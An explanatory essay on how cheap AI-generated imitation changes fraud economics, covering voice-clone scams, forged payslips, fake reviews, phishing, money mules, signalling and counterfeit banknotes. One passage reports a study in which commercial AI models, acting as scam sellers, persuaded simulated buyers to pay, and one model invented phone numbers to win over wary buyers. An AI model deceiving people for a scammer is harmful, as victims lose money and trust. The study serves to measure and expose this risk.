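# Fraud and forgery that crude imitation used to limit, and what happens as convincing imitation becomes cheap

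## How crude imitation limited fraud before generative AI

Imitation fraud is fraud in which the offender passes off something false as genuine, such as a voice on the phone, a payslip, a customer's opinion or a message from the bank. It is much older than generative AI, the programs that produce text, images, speech and video on request and that came into wide public use from late 2022. Most of the older imitations were poor. Callers sounded robotic or wrong, doctored documents had misaligned figures, fake reviews repeated one another, and scam emails were full of mistakes. People learned to look for these flaws, which limited some kinds of fraud because an offender who wanted a better imitation had to find and pay someone skilled. Generative AI has made good imitations cheap. The effect on the amount of fraud depends on how much poor imitation was limiting each kind, which varies a good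 deal.

### Four abuses and the flaws that gave them away

The best-known voice fraud is the grandparent scam, in which a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble and begs for money and secrecy. Callers had no practical way to copy the grandchild's voice, so they had to explain why they didn't sound like the grandchild. The City of Albuquerque's *Grandparent Scams*, a public warning page, mentions crying and a broken nose among the explanations. Emily Wu, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes callers who speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different.

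The excuses worked often enough that a wrong voice never stopped this fraud. In its 2018 figures, the Federal Trade Commission reported $41 million in losses to people posing as family or friends, up from $26 million the year before. The median loss was $2,000, and $9,000 among people aged 70 and over who had mailed cash. One victim who spoke to CBS News attributed the fraud's success to the script: "They knew everything about my grandson." But the fraud was laborious, because every call needed a live person who could overcome a worried grandparent's doubts. Fraudsters could instead send out thousands of recorded messages for less than a penny a call, the Associated Press (2019) reported, but a recording could not answer questions or pass as a particular person's grandson.

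Editing errors usually gave forged documents away. Fannie Mae's *Reviewing your fraud controls in QC* (2023), guidance from a company that buys home loans from American lenders, lists warning signs in loan applications, such as pay stubs with mismatched fonts, missing dollar signs or suspiciously round earnings, and bank statements on which the deposits and withdrawals do not add up to the closing balance. These look like signs that somebody altered a few figures by hand and left the rest alone. The guidance also lists an employer whose phone number the lender cannot confirm online. A forger could fix the fonts with better design work and the balance with arithmetic, but neither would supply a real employer.

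Before generative AI, sellers could buy cheap fake reviews or more expensive, convincing ones. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in the spring and early summer of 2019, they found about 23 groups, with some 16,000 members and 568 review requests each. The buyer posted a five-star review and the seller refunded the purchase. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers who lived in the United States and had a record of good reviews, and they encouraged long write-ups with photographs. Cheaper reviews came from bots or low-paid foreign writers with limited English, but Amazon's filters were more likely to catch them. Even the expensive reviews were often removed. Amazon eventually deleted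 about a third of the reviews on the products in the study, but this took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already benefited.

Poor language often gave scam emails away, as many scammers were writing in a second language. Fordham University's *Watch out for AI generated phishing attacks* (2023) describes the usual earlier advice to check messages for spelling and grammar mistakes, and Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) lists clunky grammar and odd phrasing as signs. But crude emails could also help scammers. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* treats an implausible email as a filter that puts off people who might reply but would never pay.

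### What a good imitation cost

Offenders who could not impersonate a victim convincingly could pay someone else to do it. In June 2007 two Belarusian nationals opened CallService.biz, a website that rented out English- and German-speaking callers to people holding stolen bank details. Banks trained their staff to check that a caller's voice fit the account holder, so a caller claiming to be an American woman had to speak English and sound like a woman. According to the US Justice Department's *Belarusian Operator of International Identity-Theft Website Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* (2012), the site helped more than 2,000 identity thieves commit more than 5,000 frauds before police arrested its operators in April 2010. The site had rivals in what Krebs on Security (2010) called a "relatively crowded niche" of criminal services.

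The bank's screening was an *appearance check*, which accepts something because it looks, sounds or reads right. Ringing the customer back on the number in the file is a different kind of check, because a convincing voice doesn't help an impostor pass it. *Fidelity* is how closely an imitation matches the genuine thing, as judged by whoever or whatever does the checking, so the same imitation can have high fidelity for one checker and low fidelity for another. A hired caller of the right sex and accent was good enough to convince a clerk who had never met the customer, but would not have fooled the customer's mother.

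The *cost of fidelity* is the money, skill and time needed to make one imitation good enough to pass a given appearance check. For an Amazon seller buying a fake review in 2019, it was roughly the price of the product, which the seller refunded to the reviewer, and sometimes a few dollars more. Very little of that paid for the writing. The reviewer had actually bought the product, so the review carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label, which software that writes fluent reviews for free does not provide. The only figures for forged documents are rough. Lemonnier (2024), in *A New Generation of Fake Documents Is Outrunning Conventional Anti-Fraud Capabilities*, estimates that a good fake took weeks to make before computers and days before AI, and takes seconds now. Lemonnier markets document-checking software for the company Resistant AI and offers no measurements, so the downward trend is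 more believable than the specific times.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, says generative AI caused a "cost collapse": work that used to take a video editor, a graphic designer or a voice actor now takes a typed request. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI*, less skilled criminals can now launch attacks that once required technical expertise, coordination or fluency in a language. The clearest example is the *voice clone*, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission warned that a scammer needed only a short clip of a relative's voice, perhaps from something posted online, to make one. Its advice was "Don't trust the voice", and to call the relative on a known number. Ferrara thinks the problem extends well beyond families, because many institutions built their procedures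 around proofs that were informative only because they were expensive to fake, such as a voice the clerk recognises or paperwork that looks real.

A lower price matters most when it crosses a *harm threshold*, the cost of fidelity below which a given abuse becomes worth attempting much more often. Suppose a hypothetical scam call brings in $20 on average. Nobody will hire a $200 voice actor for it, but many people may try it once the voice costs a dollar. Some real abuses may have no such threshold and grow a little with every fall in price. Others may have been profitable all along with bad imitations, as the grandparent scam was. The threshold depends on everything that affects the offender's profit besides the cost of the imitation.

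Fraud was also limited by the difficulty of *cash-out*, which means turning a successful deception into money the offender can keep. A thief who has moved $5,000 out of a victim's account has not cashed out if the bank can still reverse the transfer. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that stolen passwords were never scarce and that cash-out is much harder than it sounds, because the account holder can disown any transfer made with a stolen password. Thieves therefore rely on mules, people who accept the reversible transfer, send on an irreversible one, and lose their own money when the first is reversed.

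Fraud of that kind has a *limiting step*, which caps its total volume, so improving other steps adds little. A thief with ten thousand stolen passwords and three money mules can rob only about as many accounts as the three mules can handle. A flawless voice for calling banks would hardly raise that number, though it might raise it a lot if the thief were instead short of people who could get past the bank's screeners. The four abuses probably have different limiting steps. Someone selling a mediocre phone charger, for example, has little trouble cashing out, because Amazon pays for the sales as usual.

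The last two terms, *substitution* and *addition*, help interpret a count of AI-made fakes. Substitution means that existing offenders change tools, as when a gang that used to hire callers switches to voice clones and works through the same list of accounts. Addition is fraud that would not otherwise have happened, as when someone who would never have paid for a caller tries phone fraud because the clone is nearly free. Both increase the number of AI-made fakes that checkers see, but only addition increases fraud. If the gang makes the same number of calls with clones but succeeds more often, the extra successes are addition, even though no new offender has appeared.

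### How researchers score judgements of real and fake

Researchers who test whether people can spot fakes often score the answers with signal detection theory. Psychologists first used this method to study perception, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets it out in full. A listener hears a mix of real and fake clips and labels each one "real" or "fake". The *hit rate*, H, is the share of fake clips that the listener calls fake. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of real clips that the listener calls fake.

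The theory supposes that every clip leaves the listener with some impression of fakeness. The impression is stronger on average for fakes, but the two ranges overlap, so some real clips seem faker than some fakes. The listener says "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from fakes and the average impression from real clips, in units of standard deviation. A d′ of zero means the listener cannot tell them apart at all. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the neutral point at which the listener favours neither answer. A negative c means a readiness to say "fake", a positive c a reluctance. The formulas are

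d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Take two imaginary listeners who each hear 100 real and 100 fake clips.

| Listener | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Trusting | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |

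The two listeners are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but they would handle phone calls very differently. If 10 calls in every 1,000 were fake and these rates carried over, the suspicious listener would stop 8 of the fakes and turn away 396 genuine callers. The trusting listener would stop 6 fakes and turn away 198 genuine callers.

Listeners with equal accuracy can also differ in sensitivity. A third listener who caught 95 fakes but wrongly accused 55 real clips would also be right 70% of the time, with a d′ of about 1.52. That listener hears the difference better than the other two but loses the advantage by calling more than half of the real clips fake. Accuracy alone therefore gives little information about how well people can hear or see a fake.

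The separation matters because advice and warnings can change the criterion without changing sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from the courts, where instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities detect deepfakes, raises the possibility that warnings about manipulated clips could likewise lead people to call more authentic clips fake without catching more of the false ones. Ferrara describes the extreme version as cynicism, in which people believe nothing. They would have a perfect hit rate, but they would also reject true evidence.

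The formula for d′ separates sensitivity from leaning only if impressions of real and fake clips both follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly doubtful. Researchers also disagree on which answer to count as the hit, a choice that changes the sign of c but leaves d′ the same. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) counts an AI-generated image that the analyst calls AI-generated, so a negative c means a leaning towards "AI". *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* counts a human voice that the listener calls human, so a negative c means a leaning towards "human".

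### Can people tell, do they comply, does total harm rise?

A score of this kind measures whether people can tell an imitation from the real thing, not whether they do what the fraud requires, such as sending money, approving a refund or opening an account. A grandmother might notice that the voice is wrong and still pay because the caller is crying. Another might be completely fooled but lose nothing because she calls her grandchild's parents first. Finding out whether people comply takes experiments that observe what they do, or records of real cases.

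Total harm has to be measured across whole populations over time. It may not rise even if people cannot detect an imitation and do what the offender asks, because offenders may only have changed tools, or the difficulty of cashing out may limit fraud as tightly as before. Losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to better imitation. In the FTC's 2018 figures, reported losses to callers posing as relatives grew by more than half, though the callers were still blaming tears and broken noses for sounding different.

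## What theory predicts when good imitation becomes cheap

Fraudsters motivated by money have to profit on average. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, treats this as the main constraint on crime against internet users, because offenders have finite gains and real costs, and need methods that work on large numbers of people. Researchers who accept this still disagree about which cost limited fraud, and so about how much more fraud to expect when convincing imitation becomes cheap.

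### The offender's sum

For a single attempt,

expected gain = p × q × A − c

where p is the chance that the imitation passes the check, q is the chance of cash-out, A is the amount taken and c is the cost of the attempt. The abuse pays when c is less than p × q × A, which gives a rough figure for the harm threshold.

This example compares an employee who claims expenses with a false receipt for a $40 dinner and a gang that poses as a company director and orders the finance office to pay out $400,000. The figures below are invented, except for the gang's chance of cashing out, which is based on five thefts from American organisations that Florêncio and Herley list. Those thieves took about $5 million in total, but the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million, leaving the thieves a fifth. The thieves used stolen passwords, so the rate is only a rough guide to false payment orders.

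| | False receipt | False payment order |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (A) | $40 | $400,000 |
| Chance of passing (p) | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of cash-out (q) | 95% | 20% |
| Cost of the attempt (c) | $45 | $400 |
| Expected gain | −$14.60 | $3,600 |
| Expected gain if the cost falls by 99% | $29.95 | $3,996 |
| Expected gain if the cost stays but passing improves | −$7.00 (to 100%) | $7,600 (to 10%) |

When forging the receipt costs $45, even a perfect forgery loses money, because it brings in at most $38 on average. Once forging it costs almost nothing, it makes about $30. Forging the payment order was already profitable, so saving $396 adds only 11% to the gain, while doubling the chance of fooling the finance office more than doubles the gain. Each extra percentage point in the chance of passing is worth 38 cents to the employee and $800 to the gang. Cheaper imitation should therefore mostly lead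 to small abuses that weren't worth attempting before, while better imitation should mostly help with large ones that offenders were already attempting.

This leaves out punishment. If one forged receipt in five fails, a penalty of more than about $150 per failure wipes out the employee's gain, and losing a job costs far more than that. If the forgery passes 98% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed about $1,800. Someone with a job to lose should therefore care a lot about the forgery's quality, even for a $40 claim. An anonymous customer asking an online shop for a refund has less to lose and should care mainly about the forgery's price.

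### If poor imitation was the limiting step

If bad voices and clumsy documents were what kept an abuse small, and offenders already had victims to approach and accounts to receive the money, harm should rise sharply once convincing imitation becomes cheap enough. Ferrara gives several reasons to expect this beyond the fall in price. Offenders can generate versions until one looks right, or send out thousands of variants and see which gets the best response. They can copy a particular company's style and internal procedures. Software can also hold the conversation and change its tone when the victim hesitates. All of these should make imitations more likely to pass as genuine, as well as cheaper, so large frauds should grow along with small ones.

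Offenders have gone to great lengths to get human labour, which also suggests that it was scarce. The identity thieves who used CallService.biz paid for callers with the right voice. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites an estimate by United Nations investigators that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Gangs would hardly hold people captive to talk to victims if they had a cheap alternative.

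But this shows a shortage of people to do the talking, which differs from a shortage of good imitations. An extra trafficked worker typing messages may be no more convincing than the others. The grandparent scam also shows that some frauds did well with terrible imitations, and a voice clone may only improve the success rate of calls that offenders were already making. Ferrara describes mechanisms and individual cases but doesn't measure total losses, so the prediction of a sharp rise depends on how many abuses were held back only by a lack of good imitations. Counterfeit banknotes are an older test, because colour copiers made passable copies cheap.

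### Why a crude message can make more money

Herley, by contrast, argues that the absurd story in Nigerian scam emails helps the scammer. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange of messages and sometimes phone calls. Some people reply but then become suspicious and drop out, which wastes the scammer's effort. Herley calls these people false positives. An absurd story puts most of them off before they reply.

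In Herley's notation, d is the share of people who would yield money, G is the net gain from one of them and C is the cost of trying a person who yields nothing. Trying everyone brings in, per person,

d × G − (1 − d) × C

This is the same sum as before, with d in place of p × q and G in place of A − c, and it is positive only if d is greater than C/(G + C). For example, if one person in 100 would pay, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

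Scammers earn more by pursuing only people who seem likely to pay, but they then miss many others who would have paid. Herley considers a scammer who, given one potential victim and one person who would not pay, can pick out the victim 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a success as they lose from a failure. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy is to pursue 82% of the potential victims. If only one in 100 is, the figure falls to 34%, because pursuing more would waste too much time on people who would not pay. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of successful frauds about 24-fold.

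Scammers can do this sorting with little effort through the wording of the email. In the invented example below, a scammer sends a million emails and takes $1,000 from each person who pays.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 20 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 of labour | $8,000 | −$20,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs 2 cents | $9,998 | $19,960 |

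With human labour, the plausible email attracts twice as many victims but loses money. Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes Herley as accepting that more believable wording would bring more viable replies but less profit. His evidence is that 51% of the scam emails in one online catalogue mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. That fits the theory, but scammers copying each other's old emails would produce the same pattern.

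The absurd email loses its advantage when each reply costs less than about $5.26, because the money from the ten extra victims then more than covers the cost of the 1,900 extra replies. Herley also discusses the extreme case, such as spam, in which attempts cost nothing and there is "little point in restraint". Generative AI may now bring the cost of the conversation itself close to zero.

Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested ten commercially available AI models as sellers in a common marketplace scam. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee of $70 (or $35 now and $35 later) and never delivers. The instructions included no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to guarded. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third exchange.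 Running both sides cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with the four cheapest models.

Some models protected the buyer. Grok, made by xAI, refused all 120 times, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment on delivery. But a scammer can switch to a model that complies more readily. Guarded buyers, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person, paid in only 21% of conversations with a model as the seller. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave such buyers an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and they paid in all 16.

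These success rates are weak evidence about human victims, because Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and told them that they were in a simulation. The cost figure is more useful, since a real conversation could be 100 times longer and still cost far less than $5. But Squire left out the marketplace listing, the account that moderators might close and the work of moving the money. More replies also mean more people who might report the scammer, so each reply would carry some risk for the scammer even if the conversation were free.

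Herley's formula therefore still holds, but with a very low C it implies that scammers should write more plausible emails and answer everyone. They should also be able to profit from scams that very few people would fall for. If each victim pays $1,000, a scammer who spends $20 per reply needs one in 50 of the people who reply to pay in order to break even. At 2 cents per reply, one in 50,000 is enough.

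Cheap conversation also makes it easier for scammers to survive a run of failures. Herley describes a scammer who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. That scammer has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts, which would mean losing $20,000. At 2 cents an attempt, the loss would be $20. Scammers could then afford to try unfamiliar groups of people and learn who is likely to pay.

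*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply. ChatGPT and similar chatbots came into wide use at the same time, but the study offers no evidence that they caused the rise, and it cites earlier research on scammers' continued use of human workers.

### The shortage of accounts that can receive stolen money

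Florêncio and Herley's work on stolen passwords suggests that even free and perfect imitation would make little difference to one large class of fraud. Thieves already have access to more accounts than they can use, because they are short of money mules, the people who move stolen money for them. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) uses a thought experiment to show why moving the money is hard. Under Regulation E, a US Federal Reserve rule, a consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days loses at most $50. If untraceable, irreversible transfers were easy, any dishonest customer could send money to a secret second account, report a theft and get the money back from the bank. Fraud like this would ruin banks, and banks survive, so such transfers must be hard for customers and thieves alike.

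Phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords, shows the same thing. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal. Fidelity, an investment company that held about 100 times as much money, was one of four large firms that together attracted less than 1% of attacks. Yet Fidelity's customers logged in with just a username and password, while PayPal offered an additional security device. Florêncio and Herley attribute the difference to how much easier it is to move money out of a PayPal account, which exists for paying strangers, than out of a savings account.

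Estimates of the mule shortage vary, but all are large. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2010 Cisco report that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords or other credentials for every available mule. Researchers who watched Torpig, a single network of infected computers, found 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Most mules handle only one transfer, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, and each is worth a little under $10,000 to the gang. Even 1,000 mules would therefore bring in no more than about $10 million.

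The prices of stolen passwords are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Sellers asked for no more than about 5% of the money in an account, which suggests they couldn't empty it themselves. But these were asking prices in anonymous chat rooms, and Florêncio and Herley warn that nobody had recorded an actual sale.

*On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, a blog post by jabenninghoff (2012), reports that Krebs also objected that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. Florêncio and Herley had limited their claims to US consumers and argued that the mules ended up paying. Even if Krebs is right about who loses the money, thieves still need mules.

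A bigger limitation of the theory is that mules matter most when the account holder can deny making the transfer. Someone who believes that a grandchild is in jail may withdraw cash and mail it to the thief, doing the mule's job. A false expense claim needs no mule either, because the employer pays the claimant directly. In these frauds, a better imitation can help with cash-out as well as with passing the check, so Florêncio and Herley's limit is much weaker.

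Easier imitation might also reduce the shortage of mules. Gangs recruit mules with semi-plausible stories about working from home for a foreign company, and they could probably use an AI model to tell such stories to many more people. But new mules would still need bank accounts, and banks freeze accounts that receive stolen money. Banks also have a reason to watch customers who forward large sums, because the bank can be left with the debt. More recruits would help gangs only until banks tightened their checks on receiving accounts.

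### Signals that stop informing

Better imitation can do harm even if nobody steals anything. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an action can reveal a hidden quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality. Suppose a careful job application takes a good applicant $5 worth of effort and a weak applicant $20 worth, and improves the chance of a job by an amount worth $10. Only good applicants will write one, so employers can trust careful applications. If AI lets everyone write one with no effort, everyone will, and careful applications will no longer help employers tell good applicants from weak ones.

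Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs with a short written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored how closely each proposal fitted the job description, and gave no credit for tailoring to proposals copied from the worker's earlier ones. The site's click records showed how long most applicants had spent applying.

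On a website where workers bid $30 to $250 for jobs, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26 before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Better-tailored proposals took more effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After the release, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less time. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

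Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the written proposals while keeping everything else the same. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a way to show their ability they lost jobs to cheaper competitors. Employers were about as well off overall, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

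The fall in the value of proposals was measured, but the hiring figures come from a simulated market in which proposals carry no information. The website's actual hiring rate fell by only 3% and its job completion rate by 1%, and other changes over those years could have affected both. Similarly, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most, without winning them more interviews, and made the letters less informative. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

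Payslips can lose their value in the same way. If forgers can make them for almost nothing, honest borrowers have to prove their income some other way. Ferrara calls this extra checking an "epistemic tax". Employers may have to check more too. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin suggests live tests and short contracts for the first 10% of a job, both of which cost more than reading a letter.

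Employers on Freelancer.com ended up with somewhat weaker workers at lower prices. Lenders should lose more, because a lender who accepts a forged payslip may never get the money back. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to quickly stop relying on payslips. That would limit the fraud, but honest borrowers would keep paying for the checks that replace payslips.

### When real evidence becomes deniable

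Good fakes also help people who want to deny something true. The law professors Chesney and Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake, and the claim becomes more believable as the public learns about fakes. Public warnings could therefore help liars as well as potential victims. Listening experiments have measured a rise in distrust of real speech.

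In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, then were given invented responses from those politicians. False claims that the story was fake increased support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. This worked when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. The claims generally had no effect on trust in the media. The evidence so far is stronger for a benefit to individual liars than for a collapse of trust, and it concerns politicians, whose supporters may want to believe them.

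The same denial could be useful in fraud. In Florêncio and Herley's example of the customer who moves money and reports a theft, the bank needs evidence that the customer was involved. If it has a recording of the customer approving the transfer, the customer could claim the voice was a clone. Some honest customers will truthfully say the same thing, so the bank will wrong some real victims if it rejects every such claim and pay for invented thefts if it accepts them all. A dishonest customer doesn't need to make a fake, as long as good fakes are common enough to make the story plausible.

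### Jump, slow rise, plateau or shift

The theories predict different paths for harm over time.

| Theory | Expected path |
|---|---|
| Poor imitation was the limiting step | A jump when the cost of fidelity falls below the harm threshold, or a steeper climb if offenders' costs differ |
| Crude messages filter out people who won't pay (Herley) | Little change while people do the talking, then a rise in polished scams and a spread to ones that few people fall for |
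| Receiving accounts are scarce (Florêncio and Herley) | A plateau for thefts from accounts, with offenders shifting to frauds in which the victim sends the money |
| Costly signals stop informing (Spence) | A rise until checkers stop trusting the signal, then less fraud but a lasting cost to honest people |
| Real evidence becomes deniable (Chesney and Citron) | A slow rise that follows public awareness of fakes |

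These paths can overlap, so cheap, convincing imitation could affect fraud even if the total stayed steady. Thefts from bank accounts could stay level while scams that persuade people to send money grew.

A single abuse can also follow several paths in turn. False receipts might increase quickly once they cost almost nothing to make. An employer might then ask for card statements instead of pictures of receipts, and false claims would fall. Some of the people who made them might switch to false refund claims at online shops that still accept photographs. Honest employees would still have to find a card statement to be reimbursed for a $40 dinner.

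## Two earlier cases: counterfeit banknotes and website puzzles that test for humans

For most of the twentieth century, making a convincing fake banknote required skill in printing. The US government prints its notes from engraved plates under heavy pressure, which leaves a raised surface that people can feel. Counterfeiters mostly used commercial offset presses, which print flat, and even those required training, special supplies and a lot of money. Colour copiers, scanners and ink-jet printers removed most of these requirements. If counterfeiting had stayed small because passable imitations were scarce, it should then have grown enormously, and for a few years it seemed to.

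### The fear of a billion-dollar trade

*Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), a US National Research Council report on redesigning the dollar, put the face value of fake notes made on office copiers at $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. Copiers were getting better and cheaper. The most common type cost $36,000 on average in 1987, but by 1993 one was available for $13,500, and a basic ink-jet printer for $1,000 or less.

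Offset presses still produced 90% of counterfeits, but the committee worried more about amateurs. A professional has to print a lot of notes to recover the cost of the equipment, buys unusual supplies and involves other people, so the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, can usually find a trail. In 1991 it seized $87 million in fake notes before anyone could spend them, at least five times as much as got into circulation. An office worker who runs off a few $20 bills after hours leaves no trail. The first ink-jet cases looked like that. Between October 1992 and June 1993 the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, 115 of them involving $20 bills. In 41 of those 115, the offender had passed only one or two notes. (To *pass* a counterfeit is to get somebody to accept it as money.)

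The National Research Council also worked out how bad things could get. If the value of these notes kept doubling every year, as it roughly had since 1989, there would be eight more doublings between 1992 and 2000. Starting from $7 million,

$7 million × 2⁸ ≈ $1.8 billion

The Council gave a range of $1.6–2 billion and added that the authorities would undoubtedly act long before then. *Color Printers, Copiers Spawn a New Breed of Counterfeiters* (Rae-Dupree, 1995) reported that experts similarly feared a billion-dollar industry by 2000 if the Federal Reserve did nothing. It put the counterfeit output of copiers and computers in 1994 at $30 million. That is almost exactly what two more doublings would give, so the figure may be a projection rather than a count.

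### What the Secret Service counted

| Fiscal year | All counterfeits passed in the US | Computer-made share | Computer-made value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $32 million | 0.5% | $0.17 million |
| 1997 | $32 million | 19% | $6.1 million |
| 1998 (first five months) | $17 million | 43% | $7.2 million |
| 2001 | $47.5 million | 39% | $18.5 million |
| 2005 | $56.2 million | 56% | $31.3 million |

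The shares up to 1998 cover only ink-jet notes and come from a Secret Service agent who spoke at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, *Counterfeiting Using Personal Computers* (1998). Another agent gave Fox News the 2001 share. The 2005 figures come from the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) and include notes made on copiers. The Council's own digital share for 2005 is 54%, because it counts seized notes as well as passed ones.

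Ink-jet counterfeiting grew 35-fold between fiscal 1995 and 1997, far faster than doubling every year. Growth then slowed. In early 1998 people were passing ink-jet notes at a rate of about $17 million a year, and three years later the figure for computer-made notes was only slightly higher. That figure grew by about 14% a year from 2001 to 2005, when it reached $31 million. This is less than a fiftieth of the $1.8 billion that the doubling calculation gives for 2000.

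This comparison is a little unfair, because the Council's early figures covered everything counterfeiters produced. Adding the seized notes and the few digital ones that turned up abroad brings the 2005 figure to $39 million. *Making Money Keeps Getting Easier* (2000), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives a higher figure for 1999 of $72 million in computer-made counterfeits, including seized notes. That is hard to believe, because the article also says domestic fakes were three times as likely to be passed as seized, and people passed only about $40 million of fakes of every kind in the United States in fiscal 2000. But even $72 million is about a twelfth of what doubling gives for 1999.

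The *technology share*, the proportion of detected fakes made with a given technology, rose from 0.5% to 56% for digital methods in ten years. Between fiscal 1997 and 2005, the total value of fakes passed rose by about three-quarters, but the genuine currency in circulation worldwide also grew, from about $450 billion to about $720 billion. Americans accepted $71 in fakes for every million genuine dollars in fiscal 1997 and $78 in 2005. Counterfeiting therefore grew by about a tenth relative to the currency, while the digital share nearly tripled.

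A technology's share of counterfeiting also depends on whether one counts operations or value. Police found digital equipment in 93% of the counterfeiting operations they shut down in fiscal 2001, but these operations were small, and computer-made notes were only 39% of the value passed that year, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007). Counts of AI-made receipts can have the same problem. A curve fitted to such shares forecasts which tools offenders will use, which may have little to do with losses.

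How much counterfeiting digital printers and copiers added depends on what would have happened without them. If Americans would have gone on accepting $32 million in fakes a year, the machines were adding about $24 million a year by 2005. If counterfeiting would have kept pace with the currency, it would have reached about $51 million, and the machines were adding only $5 million. Most of the offenders seem to have been new. A federal prosecutor told the Boston Fed that very few counterfeiters who used offset printing had switched to computers, and juveniles were involved in 17% of cases with computer-made notes.

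The most recent estimate comes from a Federal Reserve economist, Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*. Americans accepted $102 million in fakes in fiscal 2023, when $2.3 trillion was in circulation. That is about 30 cents per resident and $44 per million dollars in circulation, well below the rates for 1997 and 2005. Judson also estimates the value of fakes in circulation at any one time. If a fake lasts about a month before somebody catches it, as Secret Service investigations suggest, the total is about $8.5 million. Allowing for fakes that last longer, Judson puts the likely total at $15 million, or one note in 80,000, and the maximum at about $30 million, or one in 40,000. A similar estimate for 2005 was one in 10,000, though part of the fall comes from assuming a shorter lifespan for fakes.

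### Canada had the same printers

Canadians could buy the same equipment, and Canada had the kind of surge in counterfeiting that Americans had feared. Around the turn of the century, people passed roughly 100,000 fake notes a year, according to *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), a report by the national police, the RCMP. In 2004 the number was 552,700, or about 470 for every million genuine notes, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. Those fakes had a face value of 12.9 million Canadian dollars. Ink-jet printers produced 81% of them and offset presses 1%.

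Shops had already lost confidence in large notes. In 2001 very good copies of the $100 note began turning up between Windsor and Montréal, and about 70,000 of them, with a face value of roughly $7 million, eventually entered circulation. Soon after the first news reports, 15% of retailers in the region had signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). Retailers elsewhere did the same, and at the peak about one in ten across the country refused the $100 note, which made genuine notes harder to spend.

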